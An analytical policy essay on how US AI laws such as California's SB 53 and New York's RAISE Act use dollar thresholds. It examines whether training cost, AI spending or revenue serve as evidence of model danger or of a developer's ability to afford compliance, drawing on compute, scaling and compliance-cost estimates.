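# Dollar Thresholds in AI Law: Evidence of Danger or Ability to Comply

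## Dollar thresholds in AI law and the two rationales for them

A dollar threshold in AI law limits legal duties to developers whose spending or revenue passes a set figure. In the United States, these thresholds mostly apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and companies above it must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report of November 2026. The two laws impose similar duties, requiring these companies to publish a safety framework (a document on how the company assesses and manages severe risks) and report serious incidents.

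An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if training it cost more than $100 million. A legislator could defend that threshold as a sign of danger, because a model that costs $100 million is probably among the most powerful in existence and powerful models can do serious damage. She could also defend it as a sign of ability to comply, because a developer with $100 million to spend on a model can also pay for lawyers, testers and paperwork, while a startup or a university lab can't. Both rationales support the same clause, so the number alone isn't enough to tell which one the drafters had in mind. Legislators don't have to choose between them as long as every expensive model is dangerous and every owner of one is rich.

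### Why laws use thresholds at all

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on governing this kind of AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out the following June. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to entities above that value.

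Legislators need such a rule because what they want to act on is usually hard to measure. Nobody can measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, and the science of safety testing is young even for finished models. So legislators pick something countable that tends to go along with the danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, break the task of setting a threshold into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to the features of those models, at what value of that metric the risk begins, and what to require above it. A dollar figure sets the value in the fourth question, so it can only be as good as the metric chosen in the third.

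Thresholds are convenient but arbitrary, because most risks rise gradually and a rule has to draw a line at one point. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare them to speed limits, which governments set even though driving at 66 miles per hour is hardly different from driving at 65. That seems right, and arbitrariness alone is a weak objection. A more serious problem is that the metric can fail to track the danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns about definitions that use one proxy to stand in for another, and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it.

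### Training compute and the three dollar quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). US laws commonly set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI processor, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10^26 would take roughly 53,000 chips running for ten weeks.

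Even this count depends on which training steps are included. Developers do one very large run (pre-training) and then a series of smaller ones that refine the model's behaviour (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers repeat the later steps so often that re-measuring each time would be a nuisance. The European Union's AI Act suggests counting all the compute, including what is used to generate artificial training data. The choice matters more than it used to. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry observers who put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total, with the share expected to grow.

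**Training cost** is the price of the computing power for one model. In its simplest form:

training cost = operations performed ÷ operations one dollar buys

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. They call that price rather optimistic, and their estimate excludes staff and all computing beyond pre-training. At about $2.60 an hour the same run costs $100 million, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the cost of such a run above that. A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations can therefore fall above or below a $100 million threshold depending on the rental price. To settle which price applied, SB 1047 would have had developers use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as they reasonably assessed it. A company with its own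 data centre would therefore have reported a cost based on market prices instead of what it actually spent.

**AI development spending** is everything a company spends on building AI over a period, including research, experiments and failed runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to attach to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They also suggest a narrower version that counts only spending on computing. A company's total spending can far exceed the training cost of any one model. For example, a company that spent $1.2 billion in one year on twenty training runs of $60 million each would be covered, though none of its models would reach a $100 million training-cost threshold.

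Developers can exploit that gap. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), accounting rules that exclude recomputed work and discarded branches of development would let companies keep substantial parts of the process away from oversight.

**Gross revenue** is all the money a company takes in over a period, before costs. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, SB 53 counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates for the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. An AI lab owned by a carmaker would therefore count the car sales. Other drafters count only income from AI. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes one example, Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026.

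A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, sets separate dollar thresholds for market valuation, capital raised, annual AI research spending and AI revenue. An entity meets the act's test of scale if it passes at least two of the thresholds on the list, apparently because a company can be large in one respect and small in another.

| Quantity | What it describes | When a developer can know it |
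|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One model | Estimate before training, total when the run ends |
| Training cost | One model | Estimate before training, once there is a price for computing |
| AI development spending | A company's AI work, usually over a year | Budget in advance, accounts after year-end |
| Gross revenue | A whole company, often with affiliates | After year-end |

Bommasani and colleagues call the last column "determination time", and it limits what a law can require. A rule about how to handle training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied. Because the laws use the previous year's revenue, a developer knows whether it meets the revenue threshold before it starts training, but that figure provides no information about the model it is about to train.

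### Two rationales

The risk rationale is that money spent on AI is evidence that the resulting model may be dangerous. It requires models above the threshold to be more likely to cause serious harm than models below it, by enough to justify treating them differently. Because this is a claim about probability, a few harmless expensive models or dangerous cheap ones don't refute it, though enough of either would.

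The capacity rationale holds that the money a developer spends or earns shows that it can bear the compliance cost, meaning what it pays to write the safety framework, run the tests, file the reports and undergo the audits. The argument is about the size of that cost relative to the developer's resources. A hypothetical compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 40 percent for a startup that takes in $5 million.

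The risk rationale, if true, is a reason to regulate developers above the threshold, but the capacity rationale is not. Many companies, including supermarkets, could afford to write an AI safety framework, though nobody proposes requiring them to. Lawmakers can use ability to pay to justify exempting some companies, or to answer the objection that a duty would overwhelm those it covers. A law based on capacity still needs another reason why the duty is worthwhile.

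Bommasani and colleagues illustrate thresholds with two older American laws, which happen to show the two rationales. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below the test for enterprise coverage and escape its record-keeping duties. This threshold spares small firms the paperwork and isn't meant to identify the firms that treat workers worst. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, banks with $250 billion or more in total assets count as "systemically important" and get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. They can no doubt afford the supervision, but they get it because the failure of one could harm everyone else.

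Both thresholds are in dollars and both measure the company, so a reader can't tell which rationale is behind a threshold from its unit or from what it measures. The risk rationale also fits banks better than it fits AI. A bank's size accounts for much of the harm its failure would do, while the price of a training run is less closely connected to harm. Heim and Koessler trace a chain from compute to a model's error rate in training, then to its capabilities, and then to risk, with an imperfect correlation at each link.

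People who write about AI thresholds often hold both rationales, which are compatible. Heim and Koessler list "risk-tracking" and "cost-tracking" as separate merits of training compute, the second because expensive training suggests that a developer has the resources to handle regulation. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that compute correlates strongly with capability and that, since the biggest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a rule aimed at them automatically exempts smaller developers. This overlap is convenient, but it depends on dangerous models staying expensive.

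### Matching the threshold to the aim

The California Report advises policymakers to choose a metric that fits their aim. If they want to encourage up-and-coming startups, Bommasani and colleagues suggest a test of head count or revenue. If they want to discourage misuse of particular capabilities, the natural test is the model's performance on evaluations of those capabilities. If they fear large-scale disruption from widespread use, they should measure use. By this logic, the capacity rationale points towards revenue, although Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic company-level tests in AI. The risk rationale points towards measuring the model itself, and a dollar figure is at best a substitute for that.

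Training cost fits awkwardly into this scheme because cost metrics serve both purposes. Bommasani and colleagues give competition as an example of why someone might set a cost-based threshold, since it keeps regulators' attention on models that take a lot of capital to build. They also observe that policymakers have already used training compute, which the paper classes as a cost metric, as a proxy for capability, misuse risk and downstream harm.

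Their advice is only a default, because a well-matched metric can still be impractical. Policymakers also have to ask how hard the quantity is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. The authors mention an earlier New York AI law that let each company decide whether the law applied to it, so hardly anyone complied. They also doubt that money is a good measure, because they think a model's monetary cost is difficult to calibrate across developers.

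### What counts as a mistake

Any threshold produces two kinds of error, which Arnold and Bernardo call overinclusion (covering those it should exclude) and underinclusion (missing those it should cover). They note that one threshold can produce both at once. Who should be covered depends on the rationale for the threshold.

Three hypothetical developers show how the two rationales can lead to different judgments of a $100 million training-cost threshold. A ten-person lab spends $15 million on a model that turns out to be excellent at breaking into computer systems. Exempting the lab is a serious failure under the risk rationale, but it is the intended result under the capacity rationale, because ten people could not have afforded to comply. A rich company spends $150 million on a model that turns out to pose little danger. Covering the company is overinclusive under the risk rationale but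 appropriate under the capacity rationale, because it can pay. A firm with no income borrows $150 million and trains a dangerously capable model. Covering that firm is justified under the risk rationale but not under the capacity rationale.

This makes it hard to correct a threshold without first deciding its purpose. Lowering it to cover the ten-person lab would also cover other small labs with harmless models. Drafters can instead combine conditions. A joint test covers only developers that meet every condition, which guards against overinclusion. An alternative test covers developers that meet any one condition, which guards against underinclusion. Either way, the law still uses a single boundary to decide both whether a developer is dangerous and whether it can comply.

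Arnold and Bernardo would rather separate the two rationales. They argue that moving the threshold is often a poor way to relieve a particular class of developer, and they recommend adding other tools alongside it: outright exemptions for small businesses, lighter duties for some developers, or a process for releasing a model from its obligations after months of harmless use. The threshold could then follow risk as closely as measurement allows, and a separate clause would cover whether developers can afford to comply.

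## Spending as evidence that a model is dangerous

Treating spending on a model as evidence of danger relies on three claims: more money buys more compute, more compute makes a model more capable, and a more capable model could do more harm. Each claim is true on average, but each relationship is imprecise, and the imprecision accumulates. As an illustration, if the correlation at each step were 0.8, which would be high, and the errors were independent, spending would correlate with potential harm at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Nobody knows the real correlations, but the evidence does show which steps are stronger and which are weaker.

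### Dollars buy compute

Working out a training cost requires the number of operations one dollar buys, which depends on how fast a chip works and what it costs to rent:

operations per dollar = useful operations per second × 3,600 ÷ rental price per hour

If an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, it does 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The assumed rate is about 40 percent of the chip's rated peak, because chips in a large run spend a good deal of time waiting for data from one another.

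The price of a chip-hour is harder to determine. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The run would cost about $190 million at the lower price and $245 million at the higher one.

Both figures are far above Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate, partly because Heim and Koessler use a lower rental price, $1.80, and partly because their total implies a faster chip, at about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

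| Rental price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations at 4 × 10^14 per second | Cost of 10^26 operations at about 7 × 10^14 per second |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | $125 million | $70 million |
| $2.74 | $190 million | $107 million |
| $3.53 | $245 million | $137 million |

For one type of chip in one month, this is the most reliable of the three steps, because ten times the operations cost ten times as much. Over longer periods, the price changes for reasons unrelated to any model. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January 2026 and rents for the newer H200 had risen 160 percent. At the H100 rate of increase, a run of the same model that cost $80 million in January would cost $108 million later in the year, which would put it over a $100 million threshold.

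### Compute raises capability

The main support for this step comes from scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Models with lower loss also tend to do better on tasks people care about.

Meta's Llama 3 family is a fairly clean test of the pattern, because Meta released eight text-only models of very different sizes within eight months and presumably used similar methods for all of them. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used their benchmark scores to estimate how much extra pre-training compute improves performance, then extended the estimate to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted, or slightly better.

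The trend describes models that developers build in the same way at about the same time, and is a much weaker guide to models built differently. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, with 4.5 percent as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score for a model with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Hooker credits cleaner training data and better post-training, including the use of text from large models to teach small ones.

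These comparisons weaken the case for treating spending as evidence of danger a little less than they seem to. They measure size by parameter count, and a small model trained for longer on more text can use a lot of compute. They also mostly set newer small models against older large ones, and a law aimed at the frontier doesn't depend on older expensive models staying ahead.

Hooker's objection about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast loss, but a legislator wants to know when a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Skill at writing code has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically, and many of the fitted curves are based on fewer than 100 models. She concludes that nobody has justified 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities sometimes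 jump as loss gradually improves, but they suspect that some jumps come from coarse measurement, since a test that accepts only exactly right answers will show no progress until the model gets one.

GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the pattern that the very best language models are those trained with the most compute. Defenders of thresholds could long rely on that pattern, whatever was true of weaker models, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* did so when GPT-4 was current. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

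Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, attributes this to a change in how labs use compute. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning techniques that made extra post-training far more productive, so a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of older post-training yields the same performance as $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training. A $100 million training-cost threshold would cover the developer who spent $202 million and miss the one who spent $22 million, although their models would be equally capable. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

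Heim and Koessler anticipated an effect of this size. In 2024 they cited estimates that post-training improvements can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. They didn't expect this to change the ranking of models much, since a developer with a larger model could apply the same improvements and stay ahead. OpenAI didn't do that with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the new methods weren't yet ready for a model of that size, and that competition left OpenAI no time to wait. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Coding matters especially for the risk rationale because hacking depends heavily on programming skill.

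The savings from post-training may not last. Post-training was cheap to expand because it started from almost nothing, but once it takes up a large share of the budget, tripling it will cost nearly as much as tripling the whole run. About a year before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI used this reasoning to forecast that the model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If the forecast is right, compute will again become a better guide to which models are leading, at least until developers find another way to improve models with less compute.

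### Capability that the training bill leaves out

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. It outscored the larger o1-preview, released the same day, on some mathematics and coding tests. This is a strong example for critics of thresholds, because the smaller and cheaper model was more capable in two areas that matter for misuse.

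The example combines two effects. OpenAI gave o1-mini extra training in reasoning, which would count toward a threshold that includes post-training. The model also uses a lot of compute each time it answers, which no training threshold counts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if developers can raise capability by spending more at the time of use, a model below the threshold could match models above it. Extra compute eventually stops helping, and getting past that plateau takes substantial research, so a model at the level of GPT-4 could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. Still, the paper reproduces a chart in which performance kept rising across a 10,000-fold increase.

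When a dangerous capability depends on computing at the time of use, users pay part of its cost, and a threshold based on training cost doesn't count that part. Adding it to the threshold would be awkward, because whether the law covered a developer would then depend on how people used its model. A developer could become regulated because a customer asked the model harder questions.

Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer that sets the threshold about an order of magnitude lower to allow for later improvements. With that buffer, a $100 million threshold would drop to $10 million and cover many startups.

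A developer can also get capability for free by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The developer may then only need to fine-tune it, which means training it further for some purpose. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, or under $2 million for the $190 million run above. The developer may therefore have a very capable system and a very small training bill. The accounting rules in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would mostly exclude the original developer's spending, partly because it is often untraceable and partly because everyone else can download the same model.

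How much this matters depends on how good open models are. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a personal computer trailed the frontier by a year or less. This lag doesn't translate neatly into money. A model that runs on a personal computer may have been expensive to train, so its original developer might well have passed a threshold. Still, the finding implies that high spending is a better guide to who gets a capability first than to who will have it a year later.

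### Capability raises possible harm

A more capable model can do more damage. People can misuse it for more ambitious things, since skill at finding flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. It also attracts more users, who rely on it for more tasks, so its failures have wider effects. Heim and Koessler make both points, but add that more capable models are also more accurate and harder to manipulate. They say nobody has the data to tell whether these improvements outweigh the added risks.

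The amount of harm depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people have the motive and skill to attack something, whether AI helps them more than it helps their targets, and how well institutions cope with a failure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a less direct one. Training cost is less direct still, because it also depends on the price of hardware.

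Hooker compares two models with the same amount of pre-training, only one of which then gets safety training. A threshold on pre-training treats them as equally risky. A dollar threshold that counts all spending on the model would be worse, because safety training costs money and would make the safer model look more dangerous. For this reason, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, provided they can justify the exclusion to an auditor.

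The spending needed to build a dangerous model also differs by field. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, allowed for this by setting a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. That threshold may have been too low, since Hooker found that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it by a factor of six and did not look clearly riskier than earlier models. Models that serve many languages need extra compute for each language, which increases their developers' spending without making the models more dangerous.

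### A crude filter for light duties

Heim and Koessler concede most of these weaknesses and call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They still defend it as a way to choose which models to examine, since a regulator can't examine them all. Measures that track danger better, such as tests of what a model can do, are expensive and come late. Training compute can be estimated before the run starts, and cloud providers can check it without seeing how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule also usually gets a worse model.

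They would therefore use compute as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get regulatory attention and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. On this view, a cruder metric should trigger a lighter duty. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly starts its ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates thoroughly only if it does. The EU's AI Act also lets a company whose model passes 10^25 operations show that the model poses no systemic risk.

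Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, extend the defence to cost thresholds. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to register a model with the government is procedural. They accept that a substantive rule needs careful cost-benefit analysis, which a cost threshold can't supply. A registration rule that covers the wrong company, though, results in some unnecessary paperwork. They also think ignorance about AI risk is a reason to pass process rules, because such rules produce the missing information.

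Suppose, for example, that five of 200 models are dangerous and that ten of the 200 cost more than $100 million to train. If four of the dangerous models are among those ten, then 40 percent of the expensive models are dangerous, compared with about 0.5 percent of the other 190. Registering all ten would require paperwork for six harmless models, which is a small burden compared with the benefit of finding four dangerous ones.

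Now suppose that better techniques make dangerous models cheaper to build, and only two of the five dangerous models cost more than $100 million. A model above that threshold is still about 13 times as likely to be dangerous as one below it (20 percent against 1.6 percent), so cost is still good evidence of danger. But the threshold misses three of the five dangerous models. Casper and colleagues show that a false alarm imposes little burden when the legal duty is light, but I think the main problem here is the missed models.

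Dangerous models below the threshold are the bigger problem, and a lighter duty does nothing to find them. Heim and Koessler say the filter removes models that are "highly unlikely" to pose large-scale risks. The argument depends on that claim, which cheap post-training and open-weight models have weakened since 2024.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a ranking. Regulators would score models on several measures, possibly including compute, and look closely at the top 5 to 10 percent. Hooker agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute alone should decide little, but they disagree about when regulators should use better measures. A performance ranking requires finished models, so it can't be the basis for duties that apply during training, such as protecting an unfinished model from theft.

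### What dollars add to a compute count, and what they distort

A training-cost threshold that counts only computing power gives no more evidence of danger than a compute threshold, because the cost is the amount of compute multiplied by a fluctuating price. Spending adds information when it covers things that a count of operations leaves out.

Data is the clearest case where spending can indicate danger that a compute count misses. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* notes that data written by people is expensive and uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap and uses a lot. A developer who pays thousands of biologists to write training examples could build a worrying model with modest compute, and only its spending would signal the danger. Spending is also easier to audit than compute when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because the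 buyer may not know how much compute produced them. The paper therefore recommends separate cost and compute triggers, so that a developer who games one still sets off the other.

Staff and experiments can also be evidence of danger, since developers find techniques like the ones behind GPT-5 by having good researchers run many small trials. But spending is a poor measure of both. Doubling salaries to keep engineers from leaving doesn't make a lab twice as dangerous, and a large customer that gets a discount on chips is no safer than a small one that pays the advertised rate.

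Failed runs are harder to classify. If a developer trains ten versions of a model at $30 million each and releases the best, the cost is $30 million counting only the released version, or $300 million counting all ten. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* favours the larger figure, because choosing among versions is part of how the developer got a good one. (A narrow count can omit other costs too. DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for one of its models left out the cost of the teacher model.) But $300 million overstates how dangerous the model is likely to be, since the best of ten $30 million models is unlikely to be as capable as one $300 million model.

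### One model and a whole company

A high training cost is decent evidence that a model is among the more capable of its year, and weaker evidence that it is dangerous. This justifies asking the developer questions, but not restricting the model before it has been tested. A low training cost is much poorer evidence that a model is safe, because reasoning at the time of use, fine-tuning and better post-training all add capability at little cost to the developer.

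Spending is stronger evidence of danger when it is measured across a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and most of its computing in 2024 went to experiments. In 2025 OpenAI also put less compute into its flagship's final training run and got a better model, so capability rose with company spending that year while training cost fell. The spending figures come from press reports and projections, and one company in one year proves little, but there is a plausible explanation. Companies find cheaper training methods through experiments, and a company-wide total includes what they spend on those experiments. Company spending was also the better indicator for o1-mini, a small model from a company with a very large budget. This is a large part of the case for company-wide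 triggers such as the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

A company's total spending can't show whether any of its models is dangerous, or which one. It also misses small teams that fine-tune open-weight models. The total is evidence of danger only if the money goes into the relevant kind of AI. Revenue from AI products gives some indication of how many people use a model, and therefore how far a failure would spread. Gross revenue, which can come from cars or advertising, is almost no evidence of danger.

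## Spending as evidence that a developer can afford to comply

The capacity rationale assumes that a developer who spent a large sum must have money, and that complying with the law costs large and small developers about the same amount. The first is weaker than it looks, because the developer no longer has the money it spent on the model. The second is probably true, but the estimates supporting it are rough.

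### The burden ratio

The size of the burden is a fraction:

burden ratio = compliance cost ÷ spending or revenue

Suppose compliance costs $1.5 million a year, an illustrative figure close to one of the estimates below. That is 30 percent of the cost of a $5 million project, 1.5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, and 0.3 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. The company could cover it with slightly more than one day's revenue.

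The formula can also be used to set a threshold. If a legislator thinks compliance should take no more than 1 percent of a developer's budget, she can divide the $1.5 million cost by 0.01 to get a threshold of $150 million. If she would accept 5 percent, the threshold falls to $30 million. At 1 percent, a $500 million threshold would make sense only if compliance cost $5 million a year, so anyone who defends that threshold purely on affordability must believe either that compliance costs more than $1.5 million or that it should take less than 1 percent of a developer's budget.

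This argument assumes that the cost of compliance is fixed. If the cost rose in proportion to spending, it would be the same share of every developer's spending, and a small developer would have no special claim to an exemption.

### What the duties cost

New York's RAISE Act is a fair example of what developers have to pay for. According to a National Law Review guide, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a basic report with each new or substantially modified model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 in some cases. Developers above the act's revenue threshold must also review their safety framework at least once a year and send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must "pay assessments" to the state as well, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*,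 a September 2026 report by the local radio station WRFA. Illinois adds independent audits, and California's deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days, as The Paypers notes, so a developer that operates in all three states needs procedures that satisfy each.

None of the estimates below puts a price on these three laws as enacted. The most detailed one, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), concerns a draft article of the European Union's AI Act that would have required developers to test their models, involve independent experts, and keep technical documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, estimated the cost for one model at different levels of training compute:

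| Part of the cost | Model of 10^24 operations | Model of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €824,000 | about €1,414,000 |
| Share of total investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The first figure in the table pays for five extra employees for three months at San Francisco salaries. A hundredfold increase in compute raises the total by only 72 percent, partly because The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute and that documentation costs the same for every model. These are reasonable guesses, based on interviews and the cost of similar work in other regulated industries, but they mean the table isn't independent evidence for the capacity rationale's premise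 that compliance costs are nearly fixed.

The percentages are also tiny because the group divided by a total investment that includes buying all the chips and other hardware, about €2 billion for the larger model. It defends this choice by arguing that raising the capital is the real obstacle, and that cloud providers often don't have enough chips to rent out for such a run. A startup that could rent them might pay $100 million, and the same compliance cost would then be about 1.5 percent of its spending, some twenty times the published share.

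The Future Society also counted only the work the law would add, and assumed that every covered developer already had a red team, meaning people who attack a model to find its flaws. A startup without a red team would have to pay for one too. The group used the low percentages to argue for stricter rules than those under negotiation.

American estimates of compliance costs start from hours of paperwork. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it regularly (BIS 2024). It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calculates that this is 333 hours per company. At $100.61 an hour, the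 rate that economists working for California used for lawyers, that is about $33,500 a year per company.

Industry groups thought the number of hours was much too low. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and communications companies, also asked for annual or semi-annual reports instead of quarterly ones. Rinehart quotes an executive, Peko Wan, who put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year, 17 to 24 times the figure above. Wan runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so her estimate is presumably not based on a frontier developer's accounts.

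In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart estimated the work of complying with the RAISE Act by giving several chatbots the text of the bill as it stood that June and asking how many hours a frontier company would need. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or $108,000 to $283,000 at the same lawyers' rate, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart treats the spread as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be, but it may be due more to the method. When he asked the same kind of question about the federal reporting rule, one chatbot answered 280 hours and another 1,140.

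Official estimates aren't much more reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 government paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Percentages from other kinds of AI regulation can be badly misleading when applied to frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates concern AI systems in general, most of which cost far less than a frontier model. For a $100 million training run, 17 percent would be $17 million, more than ten times what The Future Society expected. €400,000 would be less than half a percent of the cost of that run.

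Here is the burden ratio for each of the dollar figures that bear on frontier models:

| Annual compliance cost | $5 million project | $100 million training run | $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33,500 (federal reporting rule, official hours) | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.007% |
| $283,000 (RAISE bill, Rinehart's highest first-year figure) | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| $815,500 (federal reporting rule, Wan's highest figure) | 16% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
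| $1.5 million (close to The Future Society's figure for 10^26 operations) | 30% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The highest cost is about 45 times the lowest, partly because the duties differ, but none exceeds 1.5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. An estimate would have to be badly wrong for that share to be much larger, though repeated evaluations could also raise it. If a developer released five substantially modified versions of a model in a year and had to evaluate each from scratch, a $1.5 million cost would become $7.5 million, or 7.5 percent of the cost of the original run.

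### Money that has already gone

The best-known argument against training cost as a measure of size is *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025). Guido Appenzeller is an investing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Matt Perault is its head of AI policy. The firm has a direct interest because it owns stakes in the startups that a threshold would cover or exempt. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a later recorded conversation between the two, Appenzeller says he sits in those companies' board meetings. Both would rather regulate harmful uses of AI than regulate its development and exempt startups. Perault accepts the criticism that it makes little sense to exempt companies from bad policy when one could pass a good policy.

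They compare AI with construction. An expensive building almost certainly has a large developer behind it, so a law could use project cost to separate large builders from small ones. They think this fails for AI, because a small team can raise an enormous sum from investors and spend a good part of it directly on computing. Appenzeller says some startups reached $100 million in training costs within their first 12 months, and that a typical one might consist of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law.

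The amount a startup has spent can be a poor guide to what it has left. Suppose a startup raises $110 million and spends $100 million of it on training. A compliance cost of $1.5 million is 1.5 percent of the training cost but 15 percent of the remaining $10 million. If salaries and other costs come to $1 million a month, complying with the law shortens the time the company can survive from ten months to eight and a half.

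Spending is even weaker evidence that a developer can afford to comply when a law adds it up without a time limit. Perault points out that a threshold on total training costs since a company's founding will eventually cover every startup that survives. A company that spends $10 million a year would reach $100 million in a decade, even if it was never rich.

### Who paid for the model

Appenzeller and Perault's other main objection is that it can be hard to say what a model cost, or whose cost it was. Several companies may each do part of the training. They ask whether a developer that spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million to pre-train has spent $10 million or $50 million. A startup that builds on an open-weight model may have no way to find out what the model's original developer paid.

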